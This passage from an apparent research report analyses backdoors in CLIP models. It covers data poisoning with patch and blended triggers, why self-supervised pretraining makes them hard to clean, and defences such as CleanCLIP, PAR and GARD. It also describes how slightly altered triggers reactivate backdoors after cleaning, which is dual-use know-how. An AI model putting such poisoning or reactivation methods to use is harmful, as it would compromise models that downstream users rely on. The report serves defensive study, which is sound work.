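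Even if a model learns the trigger slowly or inconspicuously, the backdoor may still be removable. Anti-Backdoor Learning flags training examples that a model learns unusually fast. With 1% of the data flagged, it caught 92.8% of the poisoned images in one of Li and colleagues' supervised attacks, but only 2.4% in the contrastive version. In Bansal and colleagues' contrastive-only CLIP, it caught only 3 of 1,500 label-consistent examples. Yet Verma and colleagues removed a label-consistent backdoor from a contrastive-only encoder without losing accuracy.

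The simpler version of the visual feature account, in which SSL makes the response to the patch robust, therefore fits CLIP best. It does not require entanglement with the target class.

Distillation can largely remove a backdoor of this kind. Saha and colleagues trained a new "student" model to reproduce the similarities that a poisoned MoCo v2 model assigns to clean images. The student never trains on a triggered image, so it is unlikely to learn the response to the patch. When the clean images made up a quarter of the dataset, false positives dropped from 1,683 to 38 and accuracy dropped from 50.1% to 44.6%. With only 5%, accuracy dropped to 32.1%.

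Another option is to find and remove the poisoned images, then retrain. In *Defending Against Patch-based Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning*, Tejankar, Sanjabi and colleagues (2023) used the poisoned model to search its training data for these images. Retraining on the remaining images raised accuracy on triggered images from 38.2% to 63.7%, close to the 64.6% of a model that was never poisoned. The search's success suggests that the poisoned model represents the patch prominently. But this defense requires the original training data, which someone who downloads a CLIP model usually lacks.

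### A loss that is already low

The spent loss account needs no special fact about triggers. Take one image in a batch and let $s_k$ be the cosine similarity between its embedding and that of the $k$-th altered copy, where copy $j$ is its own. Its contribution to the loss, leaving out the factor for averaging, is

$$\ell = -\log p, \qquad p = \frac{e^{s_j/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{s_k/\tau}}$$

Here $p$ is the softmax share of the correct copy. Writing the loss as $\ell = -s_j/\tau + \log\sum_k e^{s_k/\tau}$ and differentiating gives

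$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial s_j} = -\frac{1-p}{\tau}, \qquad \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial s_k} = \frac{p_k}{\tau}\quad (k\neq j)$$

where $p_k$ is the share of wrong copy $k$. The wrong shares add up to $1-p$, so the pull towards the correct copy and the total push away from the others have the same size, $(1-p)/\tau$.

That size is $0.5/\tau$ when $p$ is 0.5 and $0.02/\tau$, or 25 times smaller, when $p$ is 0.98. These values of $p$ are invented, but they don't require very different encoders. In a batch of 64 with $\tau = 0.07$ and all wrong copies equally similar to the image, $p$ is 0.5 when the correct copy's similarity is 0.29 higher than the others', and 0.98 when it is 0.56 higher.

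When cleaning begins, $p$ should be fairly low for a contrastive-only encoder, which has never trained on the SSL loss, and high for a mixed-objective encoder, which has trained on it throughout pretraining. The same reasoning explains why fine-tuning with MMCL alone hardly affects a contrastive-only encoder.

However, small gradients alone do not explain the resistance. In plain gradient descent, making every gradient 25 times smaller has the same effect as dividing the learning rate by 25, and a defender can undo that by raising the rate. On CC6M, Verma and colleagues tried rates up to a hundred times higher for the mixed-objective encoder than for the contrastive-only one. AdamW also compensates for gradient size automatically. If small gradients were the only problem, some setting should have removed the backdoor with as little loss of accuracy as in the contrastive-only encoder.

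A more careful version is that the gradient's direction varies a lot from batch to batch. When $p$ is close to 1 for most images, the few that the encoder still confuses with others supply most of the gradient. AdamW then scales up this inconsistent gradient, and the resulting large steps could damage ordinary recognition about as much as the backdoor. This would also fit the erratic paths that mixed-objective encoders took during cleaning.

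This version predicts that giving SSL more weight relative to MMCL should help, or at least that a new loss should. Neither SSL weights of up to 8 nor deep clustering was enough. But the test of the weights was not very strict. With the invented values above, the SSL gradient would be 25 times the MMCL gradient in a contrastive-only encoder, and a weight of 8 would bring a mixed-objective encoder to only about a third of that ratio.

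The experiment with an existing CLIP checkpoint is also some evidence against the explanation that the SSL loss is already near its minimum when cleaning starts. Verma and colleagues added SSL only while that model learned the backdoor, at a very low learning rate, and the accuracy lost in cleaning still doubled. This training probably left the SSL loss further from its minimum than full pretraining would. The visual feature explanation is consistent with the result, because SSL was present whenever the model trained on the patch.

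The cleaning loss in *Perturb and Recover* would be a better test than deep clustering. It keeps MMCL but replaces SSL with a term that pushes the model's embeddings away from those of a frozen copy of the poisoned model until their average squared distance exceeds 2.15. For unit vectors, that corresponds to a cosine similarity of about −0.08, so the new embeddings are roughly perpendicular to the old ones. No pretraining objective could have minimized this term in advance. If this loss cleaned mixed-objective encoders as easily as contrastive-only ones, that would support the spent loss account. Singh, Croce and Hein tested it on models poisoned through the image-text loss without SSL.

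### Alterations that resemble the trigger

*Perturb and Recover* also has the main evidence for augmentation overlap. Singh, Croce and Hein noticed that the usual test triggers are random noise, and they suspected that CleanCLIP's strong image alterations happen to suit noise. They therefore designed triggers with more structure:

- a patch of 16 by 16 pixels with stripes one pixel wide, in random pure colours;
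- similar stripes blended faintly over the whole image, at 3% strength;
- low-contrast triangles over the whole image, at 15% strength;
- the word "Watermarked" in red, at 50% strength.

They poisoned OpenAI's finished CLIP models by training them for five more epochs on about 400,000 pairs, 2,000 of them poisoned. They then cleaned the models with 250,000 trusted pairs. Here is the ASR, in percent, before cleaning, after CleanCLIP, and after PAR, their own method.

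| Trigger | ResNet-50: before | CleanCLIP | PAR | ViT-B/32: before | CleanCLIP | PAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise patch | 99.2 | 14.5 | 6.3 | 89.9 | 6.4 | 0.1 |
| Striped patch | 99.8 | 62.3 | 42.4 | 99.1 | 86.8 | 50.1 |
| Blended noise | 99.4 | 19.5 | 0.0 | 50.9 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Blended stripes | 95.6 | 61.8 | 0.1 | 99.8 | 15.2 | 0.1 |
| Blended triangles | 85.7 | 48.7 | 10.3 | 99.7 | 91.4 | 15.9 |
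| Blended text | 95.6 | 42.4 | 18.1 | 99.8 | 62.9 | 37.3 |

CleanCLIP did worse on every structured trigger than on the corresponding noise trigger, at similar accuracies (about 53% for the ResNet-50 and 55% for the ViT). On a larger model, ViT-L/14, the striped patch still had an ASR of 84.5% after CleanCLIP. All these models learned their backdoors without SSL, so leaving SSL out of pretraining does not guarantee that CleanCLIP will work, even if it makes noise patches removable.

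Singh and colleagues tested the cause directly by adding stripes to CleanCLIP's set of image alterations. On the ResNet-50 backdoored with blended stripes, ASR dropped from 61.8% to 0.1%, and accuracy stayed at 53%. On the ResNet-50 backdoored with blended text, ASR dropped only from 42.4% to 34.6%.

The stripes result occurs because SSL now pulls the embedding of a striped picture towards that of the same picture without stripes, which is the opposite of what the backdoor does. An alteration that looks like the trigger supplies the triggered examples that ordinary cleaning data lack. *Perturb and Recover* points out that removing a known trigger is trivial. The experiment shows that overlap between the alteration and the trigger is sufficient for cleaning to work, but it is less clear whether overlap is necessary.

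Singh and colleagues suggest that noise triggers are easy to remove because noise is "most likely" among the alterations. This seems wrong, because PyTorch's AutoAugment, which Bansal and colleagues used, can rotate, shear, recolour and change the sharpness of images but has no operation that adds random noise. Its operations could still disrupt a pattern of noisy pixels, but they resemble the trigger much less closely than added noise would.

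Overlap can't explain some other results in the table. On the ResNet-50, blended stripes survived CleanCLIP better than triangles or text did. On the ViT, they survived far worse, although the alterations were the same. ASR also varied with the target word. With the same kind of striped patch on the ResNet-50, CleanCLIP left an ASR of 62.3% for "banana", 37.7% for "refrigerator" and 72.9% for "strawberry". When Singh and colleagues repeated PAR three times on the striped patch, ASR varied by only about 6 points, so the 35-point spread between words is probably not all chance. Something about the connection between the trigger and the word must also matter, which is consistent with the link account.

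PAR doesn't use AutoAugment, but it adds Gaussian noise to half of its images and cuts small patches out of half. Against blended stripes, ASR was 18.7% with cut-outs alone and 0.2% with noise alone, so noise was more effective even though it doesn't look like stripes. PAR did worst on the striped patch with both encoders, as CleanCLIP did on the ResNet-50, so that patch may simply be a difficult trigger to remove.

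Overlap alone can't explain the effect of the pretraining objective. Verma and colleagues used the same noise patch and the same cleaning method on both kinds of encoder, so the overlap was identical. But overlap may combine with the visual feature account. If AutoAugment disturbs a contrastive-only encoder's response to noise patches, that would explain why cleaning works on that encoder. A mixed-objective encoder has learned to recognise the patch through the same distortions, so they would no longer disturb its response. The combined explanation predicts that pasting random noise patches onto the trusted images during cleaning should also work on mixed-objective encoders.

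### An experiment that would separate the accounts

The table compares each account, taken alone, with the main results. "Open" means that the account makes no clear prediction.

| Result | Cross-modal link | Visual feature | Spent loss | Augmentation overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMCL alone leaves the noise patch in contrastive-only encoders | Expected | Open | Expected | Expected |
| CleanCLIP removes the same patch cheaply from contrastive-only encoders but not from mixed-objective ones | Not expected | Expected | Expected | Not expected |
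| Adding SSL only while the model learns the backdoor makes removal costlier | Not expected | Expected | Weakly expected | Not expected |
| More weight on SSL does not clean mixed-objective encoders | Not expected | Expected | Not expected | Open |
| Deep clustering does not clean them either | Open | Open | Not expected | Expected |
| Structured triggers survive CleanCLIP in encoders poisoned without SSL | Not expected | Open | Not expected | Expected |

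The visual feature account best explains the effect of the pretraining objective, and augmentation overlap best explains the effect of the trigger. But the visual feature account was put together here partly with these results in mind, so its agreement with them is weak evidence. It needs a test whose outcome is not yet known.

Researchers could test these explanations by training three new encoders on the same poisoned data with the noise patch, applying MMCL to all pairs and varying only the SSL term. The first encoder would use only the image half of SSL, and the second only the text half. The third would use both halves but leave the poisoned pairs out of the SSL term, which is possible because the researchers know which pairs they poisoned.

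| SSL used in pretraining | Cross-modal link | Visual feature | Spent loss | Augmentation overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images only | Cleans easily | Resists | Resists | Cleans easily |
| Texts only | Cleans easily | Cleans easily | Cleans easily | Cleans easily |
| Images and texts, clean pairs only | Cleans easily | Cleans easily | Resists | Cleans easily |

The third encoder matters most because the two accounts predict different results for it. Leaving the patched 0.05% of pairs out of SSL would hardly change how low the SSL loss gets on ordinary images, so the spent loss account predicts that this encoder would resist cleaning as much as an ordinary mixed-objective one. The visual feature account predicts that it would clean easily, because SSL would never be applied to a patched image and so couldn't strengthen the response to the patch.

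A model pretrained with SSL on the text encoder alone can test all four explanations. If the spent loss account is right, clean fine-tuning should remove the model's backdoor easily, because the image half of SSL would still be new to the image encoder. If the backdoor survived anyway, the cause would have to involve how the text encoder arranges captions about bananas, which none of the four explanations covers.

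All the encoders, including new contrastive-only and mixed-objective ones for comparison, would need the same batch size and the same cleaning search. Each would also need a version pretrained on unpoisoned data, to show how much accuracy the cleaning removes when there is no backdoor, for a total of ten pretraining runs before any repeats. This is feasible for a university group with 3 million pairs, since Bansal and colleagues trained models of this size on two A6000 graphics cards.

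## Measurements of where a backdoor sits in CLIP

The explanations for the resistance disagree about how a backdoored model comes to label a patched image of a dog as a banana. ASR and accuracy don't show this, because they measure only what the model predicts. A few studies have examined CLIP's embeddings or individual components.

### What "stored" could mean

A backdoor could depend on how the image and text embeddings relate to each other. The image encoder would then represent the patch as an ordinary visual detail, and the attack would work only because the text encoder places "banana" near the embeddings of patched images. One can test this by discarding the text encoder and training a new classifier on the image embeddings. If the backdoor depended on the text encoder, the attack success rate (ASR) should drop to about that of an unpoisoned model.

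The backdoor could also be a direction in the image embedding space. The trigger would then shift the embeddings of very different images in the same direction, regardless of the classifier applied to them. Evidence for this would be a large shift between the embeddings of an image and its triggered copy that is consistent across images. Subtracting this shift should restore the correct prediction.

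A backdoor's location could also mean particular layers and components. Researchers test a component by switching it off, or by replacing its output on a triggered image with its output on the original image, and checking whether the attack success rate (ASR) falls.

All three descriptions can fit the same model, because some set of components must produce the shift, and the shift is harmful because of where the text embeddings lie. Attacks also differ in the output they act through. *Beyond Native Success* (2026) distinguishes between attacks on the image features, attacks that may need the image-text score, and attacks that enter through the text. Researchers usually test a backdoor on the output it was designed for, but a system built on the same model may use a different output.

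### How far a trigger moves an image

Bansal and colleagues measured how far the Blended trigger moved image embeddings, on a scale where 0 means identical embeddings and 2 means perpendicular ones. The distance was 1.62 in the poisoned model, 0.57 after CleanCLIP, 0.71 after supervised fine-tuning, and 0.4 in the clean model. The Blended trigger covers the whole image, which explains why it moved embeddings noticeably even in the clean model. A patch covering half a percent of the image would presumably move them less, so 0.4 is not a baseline for the patch attack.

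CleanCLIP removed 86% of the excess distance relative to the clean model, and supervised fine-tuning removed 75%. But supervised fine-tuning reduced the ASR of the same Blended attack to 0%, while CleanCLIP left it at 9.8%. The distance measures how far the trigger moves an image but not in which direction. After supervised fine-tuning, the trigger still moved images quite far, but not towards bananas.

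The 86% may also overstate CleanCLIP's effect on the backdoor. Its self-supervised term trains the encoder to give a picture and a distorted copy similar embeddings, which would probably reduce the distance in an unpoisoned model too. The right baseline is an unpoisoned model after the same fine-tuning. If that model's distance were 0.3, for example, ordinary sensitivity to noise would not explain almost half of the 0.57 measured after CleanCLIP.

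Bansal and colleagues also compared triggered images with clean photographs of bananas. In the poisoned model, the distance between the two groups was 1.5, a cosine of 0.25. The triggered images were close enough to the text "banana" to get that label, but far from the photographs of bananas, which stayed among the other clean images. The image-text loss allows this because it matches each image with its caption and never compares two images directly. But in the image-only contrastive models that Li and colleagues studied, triggered images overlapped with clean images of the target class.

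After CleanCLIP, the distance from a triggered dog to real bananas was only 0.5, slightly less than its distance from its own original. This is strange, because cleaning should return a triggered dog to the other dogs. Perhaps cleaning moved all image embeddings closer together, or 0.5 may be the distance between the average positions of two groups, which hides the differences between individual pictures. The distance between unrelated clean images in the same model would help to decide between these explanations, but Bansal and colleagues don't give it.

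*Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* reports that poisoned examples have far sparser neighbourhoods in CLIP's embedding space than clean ones. This is consistent with triggered images forming a small group apart from the rest. If only one image in ten thousand carries the trigger, a triggered image has very few close neighbours in any sample of the data. This sparsity helps detect poisoned data, but it doesn't show which weights map triggered images to that region.

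### The same encoder with a new classifier

Bansal and colleagues tested the patch backdoor without the text encoder by freezing the image encoder and training a linear classifier on its outputs, using only clean ImageNet images. The ASR was 89.81%, compared with 99.94% for zero-shot classification, which uses the text encoder. The backdoor in this model therefore doesn't depend solely on the relation between the two encoders. The text encoder did matter during pretraining, when the banana captions determined where the embeddings of patched images moved.

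A classifier trained on clean pictures labels patched ones "banana" even though the Blended measurements put triggered images far from real bananas. A linear classifier scores an image for each class by taking the inner product of the image's embedding with that class's weight vector. Pretraining pulled both real bananas and patched pictures towards banana captions, so their embeddings probably share a component in that direction and differ in most others. The classifier learns from real bananas that this component indicates a banana, and patched pictures have a lot of it.

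A new linear classifier on the cleaned encoder had an ASR of 3.73%, and its accuracy stayed at 40%. Zero-shot classification after CleanCLIP had an ASR of 10.46%. If both figures come from the same cleaned model, it passes the 5% threshold only with the linear classifier.

A low ASR under a new classifier is therefore weak evidence that the response to the trigger is gone. Let $u$ be the embedding of an image, $u'$ that of its triggered copy and $\delta = u' - u$ the shift that the trigger causes. Let $w_b$ and $w_c$ be the classifier's weight vectors for "banana" and some other class $c$. The trigger changes the banana score relative to the other score by

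$$\langle w_b - w_c,\ \delta\rangle$$

The prediction becomes "banana" only if this change is large enough for every other class. A large shift in another direction leaves the ASR at zero, but a different classifier might still respond to it.

A stricter test would be to train a classifier to distinguish the cleaned model's embeddings of triggered images from its embeddings of ordinary ones. The same test would be needed on an unpoisoned encoder, since it also represents visible patches to some extent. Only higher classifier accuracy on the cleaned model would count as a sign that some of the backdoor remains.

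Supervised fine-tuning changes the image encoder as well as the classifier. Bansal and colleagues trained on their 50,000 labelled images for 10 epochs at a learning rate of 0.0001, ten times the default for CleanCLIP. This removed the patch and Blended backdoors and cut ASR to 0% for WaNet and 0.17% for the label-consistent attack. With the patch backdoor, accuracy was about the same as with the frozen encoder. Together, the two experiments show that training a new classifier on clean labels removed the backdoor only when the encoder's weights also changed.

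These results don't show that the backdoor was separate from the rest of the encoder. ASR was also 0% after fine-tuning on only 5,000 images, when accuracy was 12.43%, and on 10,000, when it was 21.88%. Bansal and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning on even a little data may make the encoder forget much of its pretraining. The low accuracy could also have a simpler cause, since 5,000 images give the classifier only five examples per class. Even if that explains the low accuracy, the 0% ASR may still reflect broad overwriting of the encoder.

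*Neural Antidote* (Kong, Fang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a defence on the text side, which learns a prompt for each class instead of fine-tuning the whole model. If the image encoder stays unchanged, this can only move the class descriptions away from triggered images, and the trigger still shifts the image embedding. Another classifier later trained on that encoder could therefore have the backdoor too.

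### Attention heads and MLPs

He, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at Backdoor Attacks on CLIP*, looked for the components responsible. Their method suits vision transformers. Each layer has several attention heads, which move information between the squares of the image, and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron), a small network that processes each square separately. Every component adds its output to a running total, so the final representation of an image is a sum. In simplified form, ignoring rescaling, it is

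$$z = z_0 + \sum_{l}\sum_{h} a_{l,h} + \sum_{l} m_l$$

where $a_{l,h}$ is the contribution of head $h$ in layer $l$, $m_l$ is that of the layer's MLP, and $z_0$ is what the image had at the start. The inner product of $z$ with the text embedding of "banana" splits into the same terms. One can therefore calculate how much each component pushes a triggered image towards the target.

He et al. found that patch triggers mainly affect attention heads, most of them in the last layer, while triggers spread over the whole image mainly affect MLPs in several late layers. This makes sense because a patch occupies only a few of the squares the model divides the image into, and attention carries information from those squares to the summary of the image. Faint noise covers every square, so each MLP can respond to it directly.

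A patch did not affect every head in the last layer, and some heads kept their ordinary roles, such as representing colour or location. He and colleagues used these findings to build defences that run while the model classifies images, and they report that the defences work. The defences repair the outputs of affected heads or reject images that affect too many heads. Successfully repairing heads is stronger evidence of where the backdoor sits than finding an unusual activation, because it shows that changing those heads' outputs changes the prediction.

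However, the sum attributes the final signal to the component that adds it, even if that component only passes on something that earlier layers computed. The last layer may therefore add the patch's signal to the output, while earlier layers recognise the patch. Fine-tuning could break the backdoor by disrupting either step.

These findings are also hard to apply in practice to the main comparison by Verma and colleagues, because most of their encoders are ResNet-50s, which have no stack of attention heads and MLPs. The method would suit the two vision transformers they trained, one with MMCL alone and one with MMCL plus SSL.

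Some backdoors have no separate trigger to locate. *Backdooring CLIP through Concept Confusion* (2025) describes an attack that manipulates concepts the model has already learned, without adding a pattern to the image. A defender could hardly delete the part of the encoder that responds to the triggering concept, because the model also needs it for ordinary recognition. The defender could safely remove only the false connection between that concept and the target.

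### Finding the direction without the trigger

If a backdoor is a direction in which the image embedding moves too easily, a defender might find it by searching for the small changes to an image that move its embedding furthest. *GARD* (Wang, Cai et al., 2026) tried this on two backdoored vision transformers. One was attacked with BadVision, which spreads a faint optimised trigger over the whole image. The other was backdoored with a 16-by-16-pixel patch from BadCLIP, placed in the bottom right corner of the image. Both attacks used "mushroom" as the target.

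For each of 256 images, they optimised a faint change to the whole picture and, separately, a 32-by-32-pixel patch in the centre. The search used neither the trigger nor the target. The next table shows how much each change raised the probability of "mushroom" compared with a random change of the same kind. It also shows where "mushroom" ranked among the 1,000 classes by its increase over the clean images.

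| Backdoor | Faint change to whole image | Rank of target | Patch in the centre | Rank of target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadVision, whole image | +30.61 points | 1 | +0.03 points | 218 |
| BadCLIP, corner patch | +0.11 points | 147 | +3.43 points | 1 |

The search found the attacker's class both times, but only when the change had the same broad shape as the trigger. The exact size and position of the patch mattered little. The increase of 3.43 points is small, but the class's high rank is stronger evidence. Each encoder is also a partial control for the other. If patches generally made CLIP more likely to classify images as "mushroom", that class should also have ranked high when the centre patch was tested on the BadVision encoder.

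These results support the idea that the image embedding has a sensitive direction, and they also show that some kinds of input reach it more easily than others. This fits He and colleagues' finding that patches and whole-image triggers affect different components.

Wang and colleagues then used this search in a defence. In each round, they find image changes that move the embedding far, then train the encoder to give the changed images the same embeddings as the originals, while MMCL keeps images aligned with their captions. With 20,000 clean images, this brought the ASR below 1% for six attacks on each of two encoders, a ViT-B/32 and a ResNet-50. Training against patches was critical for defending against BadCLIP, as was training against whole-image changes for BadVision.

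*InverTune* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar search to guess the target class, then reconstructs a trigger and fine-tunes the model against it. Wang and colleagues report that InverTune picked the wrong target when the trigger covered the whole image, which badly weakened the cleaning. A defence that depends on locating the backdoor can therefore fail when its search is designed for a different kind of trigger.

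### Whether a removed backdoor can come back

A model with a low ASR may still contain much of the machinery that produced a high one. Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024), in *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, propose a measure of what remains, which they call the backdoor existence coefficient. They first find the neurons in the poisoned model that respond most to the trigger. Then they compare how those neurons behave on triggered images in the poisoned model and in the cleaned one:

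$$\rho = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\frac{S^{(l)}_{\text{cleaned}} - S^{(l)}_{\text{unpoisoned}}}{1 - S^{(l)}_{\text{unpoisoned}}}$$

Here $L$ is the number of layers, and each $S^{(l)}$ is the similarity between a model's activations in layer $l$ and those of the poisoned model, where 1 means identical. The coefficient is 1 for the poisoned model and 0 for the unpoisoned one. In image classifiers, it stayed high after several defences had reduced the ASR to almost zero.

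The coefficient may overstate how much of the backdoor remains. The cleaned model starts from the poisoned model's weights, so its activations should resemble the poisoned model's more than a separately trained model's would, even if the backdoor is gone. Running the same calculation on neurons that do not respond to the trigger would show how much of the similarity comes from starting with those weights.

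Zhu and colleagues also tried to reactivate backdoors by slightly altering the trigger, without changing any weights. On CLIP, they limited each change to 5% of the pixel value range. They either chose the changes using the cleaned model itself or transferred changes chosen using other cleaned models. The figures below are ASRs after CleanCLIP, in percent. SIG is a trigger made from a regular signal pattern, and TrojanVQA is an attack designed for models that answer questions about images.

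| Attack | Original trigger | Altered using the model itself | Altered using other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 17.29 | 57.76 | 47.30 |
| Blended | 18.57 | 89.61 | 72.65 |
| SIG | 21.68 | 87.04 | 82.55 |
| TrojanVQA | 49.82 | 87.43 | 78.25 |
| Average | 26.84 | 80.46 | 70.19 |

Small optimised changes can fool models that were never poisoned, so these numbers are weaker evidence for a dormant backdoor than they look. Zhu and colleagues tested this on image classifiers, using access to the model to alter the trigger. The altered trigger succeeded on average 79.31% of the time in backdoored classifiers that had been cleaned and 61.72% of the time in classifiers that were never poisoned, so most of the effect did not need a backdoor. The gap was largest on Tiny ImageNet, where the rates were 71.04% and 39.76%.

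That comparison doesn't include CLIP, so it is unclear how much of the 80.46% comes from the old backdoor. The patch was the hardest trigger to reactivate, which is mildly reassuring for the experiments with patches. But an altered trigger that works is useful to an attacker whether or not it relies on the old backdoor, so a defender who checks only the original trigger will underestimate the risk.

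There seems to be no published test of whether a backdoor removed from CLIP returns after brief retraining. The closest observation is that a mixed-objective encoder's ASR sometimes rose again late in cleaning. The experiments with five poisoned pairs kept those pairs in the data throughout cleaning, so they tested whether cleaning works, not whether its effect lasts.

One could test directly whether a backdoor survives cleaning by giving a poisoned encoder and a never-poisoned encoder the same clean fine-tuning. Both would then be trained on the same few poisoned pairs until they reached an attack success rate of, say, 50%. If the originally poisoned encoder got there in far fewer steps, some of the backdoor had survived.

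### The missing measurement on mixed-objective encoders

None of these studies reports an internal measurement of a backdoor in a mixed-objective encoder. Bansal and colleagues trained several such encoders but reported no embedding distances for them. Zhu and colleagues worked with OpenAI's CLIP, as did Wang and colleagues, and its original training used only the image-text loss. The claim that SSL causes CLIP to store the backdoor somewhere else is therefore an inference from how hard the backdoor is to remove.

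The inference could easily be wrong. The same attention heads might carry the backdoor in both kinds of encoder but respond to the patch more reliably in one of them. Or the backdoor might be in the same place, but fine-tuning might move the weights of a mixed-objective encoder in directions that do less to remove it. Verma and colleagues' results on accuracy and ASR do not distinguish these possibilities.

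A method used to locate backdoors in language models could be adapted to CLIP. *Uncovering Hidden Triggers* reports that switching off about 3% of a language model's attention heads reduced ASR by more than 90%. It also reports that changing a single internal representation with a vector derived from those heads could raise ASR to nearly 100% on inputs without a trigger. Together, these results show that the heads are needed for the backdoor and that their signal is enough to activate it.

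The equivalent experiment for CLIP would use vision transformers pretrained on the same poisoned data with the same batch size, with and without SSL. For each patched image, researchers would replace one head's output with its output on the unpatched original and measure how far the image moved away from "banana". They would then replace more heads, starting with the most influential, until ASR fell to 5%. Switching off the same heads on ordinary images would show how much accuracy depends on them. If the mixed-objective encoder needed many more replacements, or if its heads mattered more for ordinary recognition, that would help explain why cleaning it reduces its accuracy so much. If the same few heads were responsible in both encoders, the explanation would have to be how those heads respond to fine-tuning.

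A measurement that needs much less compute could test whether SSL makes the response to the patch robust. The test would be to distort 500 patched images with AutoAugment and measure how strongly the patch still moves their embeddings towards "banana", compared with identically distorted images without the patch. If SSL does make the response robust, distortion should weaken the shift much more in a contrastive-only encoder than in a mixed-objective one. Given the trained encoders, this requires no further training and only a few thousand image embeddings. Unpoisoned encoders of both kinds should be tested too, because SSL changes how any encoder responds to distorted images.

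## Which training recipes defences are tested on and which are in use

Verma and colleagues first reported in 2023 that the pretraining objective affects cleaning. All five defences in the table below came later, but none of their reported tests uses a mixed-objective encoder. Several research groups have released encoders whose pretraining includes self-supervised losses.

### Five later defences and the models they cleaned

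This report has already mentioned four of these defences. PAR, from *Perturb and Recover*, pushes a model's embeddings away from those of the poisoned version. Kong and colleagues learn new text prompts and leave the encoders unchanged. InverTune, by Sun and colleagues, estimates the target and reconstructs a trigger. GARD, by Wang and colleagues, searches for image changes that shift the embedding a lot and trains the encoder to ignore them.

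The fifth is EftCLIP, which Hossain, Sajeeda and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Robust Defense Strategies for Multimodal Contrastive Learning*. It uses the poisoned model to list the objects in an image, then uses a separate segmentation model to try to locate each one. If CLIP lists an umbrella and the segmentation model can't find one, the image may contain a trigger. EftCLIP then fine-tunes the model as CleanCLIP does, on trusted pairs chosen to include more examples of the labels that seem affected.

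| Defence | Pretraining objective and data | Image encoder | How the poison got in | Triggers | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAR, *Perturb and Recover* | Image-text loss only; OpenAI's 400 million pairs, also SigLIP | ResNet-50, three vision transformers | Fine-tuning on 400,000 pairs, 2,000 poisoned | Noise, stripes, triangles, text, WaNet, BadCLIP | ASR of 0% to 42.4% on ResNet-50 |
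| Prompt tuning, Kong and colleagues | Image-text loss only; OpenAI's 400 million pairs | ResNet-50 | Fine-tuning on 500,000 pairs, 1,500 poisoned | Seven, including patch, Blended, WaNet and BadCLIP | Average ASR of 0.39%, accuracy of 58.86% |
| EftCLIP, Hossain and colleagues | Image-text loss only; 3 million pairs, also OpenAI's 400 million | ResNet-50 | Pretraining, 1,500 poisoned; fine-tuning for OpenAI's model | Patch, WaNet, TrojanAttack, TrojanNet | Patch ASR of 9.70% (3 million pairs) and 13.87% (400 million) |
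| InverTune, as tested by Wang and colleagues | Image-text loss only; OpenAI's 400 million pairs | ResNet-50, ViT-B/32 | Fine-tuning on 500,000 pairs, or training the encoder directly | Patch, Blended, SIG, BadEncoder, BadCLIP, BadVision | ASR of 0.08% to 55.70% |
| GARD, Wang and colleagues | Same as InverTune | Same | Same | Same | ASR below 1% in all 12 tests |

SigLIP is the only model in the table with a different image-text loss. Its sigmoid loss classifies each image-text pair separately as a match or a mismatch, while MMCL compares each image's caption with the other captions in the batch. Like MMCL, it has no term that compares images with images. PAR reduced the ASR of the striped patch on SigLIP to 36.6%, and CleanCLIP reduced it to 56.8%. These results show that CleanCLIP and PAR can be tried on other models, but they don't resolve the question about self-supervision.

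The count of zero also holds for CleanerCLIP and TSC, two fine-tuning defences missing from the table, in the tests that Liang, Jing and colleagues (2026) report in *BadCLIP++*. They cleaned OpenAI's ResNet-50 with CleanerCLIP, TSC, CleanCLIP and plain fine-tuning. CleanerCLIP worked well against several older triggers, TSC left most of them nearly intact, and a new attack survived all four defences. They also tested whether poisoned data made for one model works on another, using FLAVA, a model pretrained with losses on images and texts separately as well as together. Several attacks succeeded on FLAVA, so researchers could build a poisoned version and try to clean it.

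Researchers test defences on a narrow range of models mainly because of cost, which *Perturb and Recover* explicitly gives as the reason for poisoning models that are already pretrained. OpenAI's CLIP is free to download, accurate and quick to poison, but researchers who use it can't choose its pretraining objective.

Two tests used models trained from scratch on poisoned data. EftCLIP tested a model trained on 3 million pairs, and PAR was tested in a small experiment on a model trained on a million pairs with the Blended trigger. PAR cut that model's ASR from 91.3% to 0%, and accuracy rose slightly from 5.9% to 6.1%. Poison from pretraining is therefore not always harder to remove than poison from fine-tuning. But the model's accuracy was so low to begin with that the experiment gives little evidence of how much accuracy a useful model would lose during cleaning.

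### The way the poison got in also matters

Researchers have to be careful about using a backdoor planted by fine-tuning to represent one planted during pretraining. The patch backdoor that Bansal and colleagues planted during pretraining still had an attack success rate of 89.81% after a new linear classifier replaced the text encoder. Liang and colleagues ran a similar test on OpenAI's ResNet-50, which they had poisoned by fine-tuning. Their patch attack succeeded 97% of the time in zero-shot classification but less than 1% of the time with the new classifier.

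A new classifier is thus a nearly complete defence in one experiment and almost useless in the other. The timing of the poison may explain the difference. A short fine-tuning run may move patched images only far enough to match the text "banana", while 64 epochs of pretraining may build a response that also affects other classifiers. But OpenAI's model had also trained on over a hundred times as much data, and its new classifier was about 64% accurate, compared with about 40% for the other model's. A classifier with better features may rely less on the direction the patch affects. At least one of the backdoors Liang and colleagues tested, a more elaborate one, also survived the new classifier.

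The difference matters for systems such as LLaVA, which answer questions about images and use CLIP's image encoder but not its text encoder. *Perturb and Recover* states that a backdoor of the type it studies doesn't work without the text encoder. This fits Liang and colleagues' patch result, but Bansal and colleagues' result suggests it would be unsafe to assume the same of a model poisoned in pretraining.

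In image-only models too, a defence that worked under one training objective mostly failed under another. Anti-Backdoor Learning detected most of the poisoned images in one of Li and colleagues' supervised attacks but hardly any in the contrastive version.

Wang and colleagues incidentally provide another example. They fine-tuned poisoned copies of OpenAI's ViT-B/32 on 500,000 clean pairs with the image-text loss alone. ASR fell from 99.92% to 44.09% for a yellow patch planted through false captions, and from 99.38% to 0.12% for a white patch planted with BadEncoder, which trains the image encoder directly. The white patch was larger, so size or colour could explain part of the gap. BadVision also trains the encoder directly, but its backdoor kept an ASR of 38.14%, so direct training alone does not make a backdoor easy to remove.

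### One baseline with four different results

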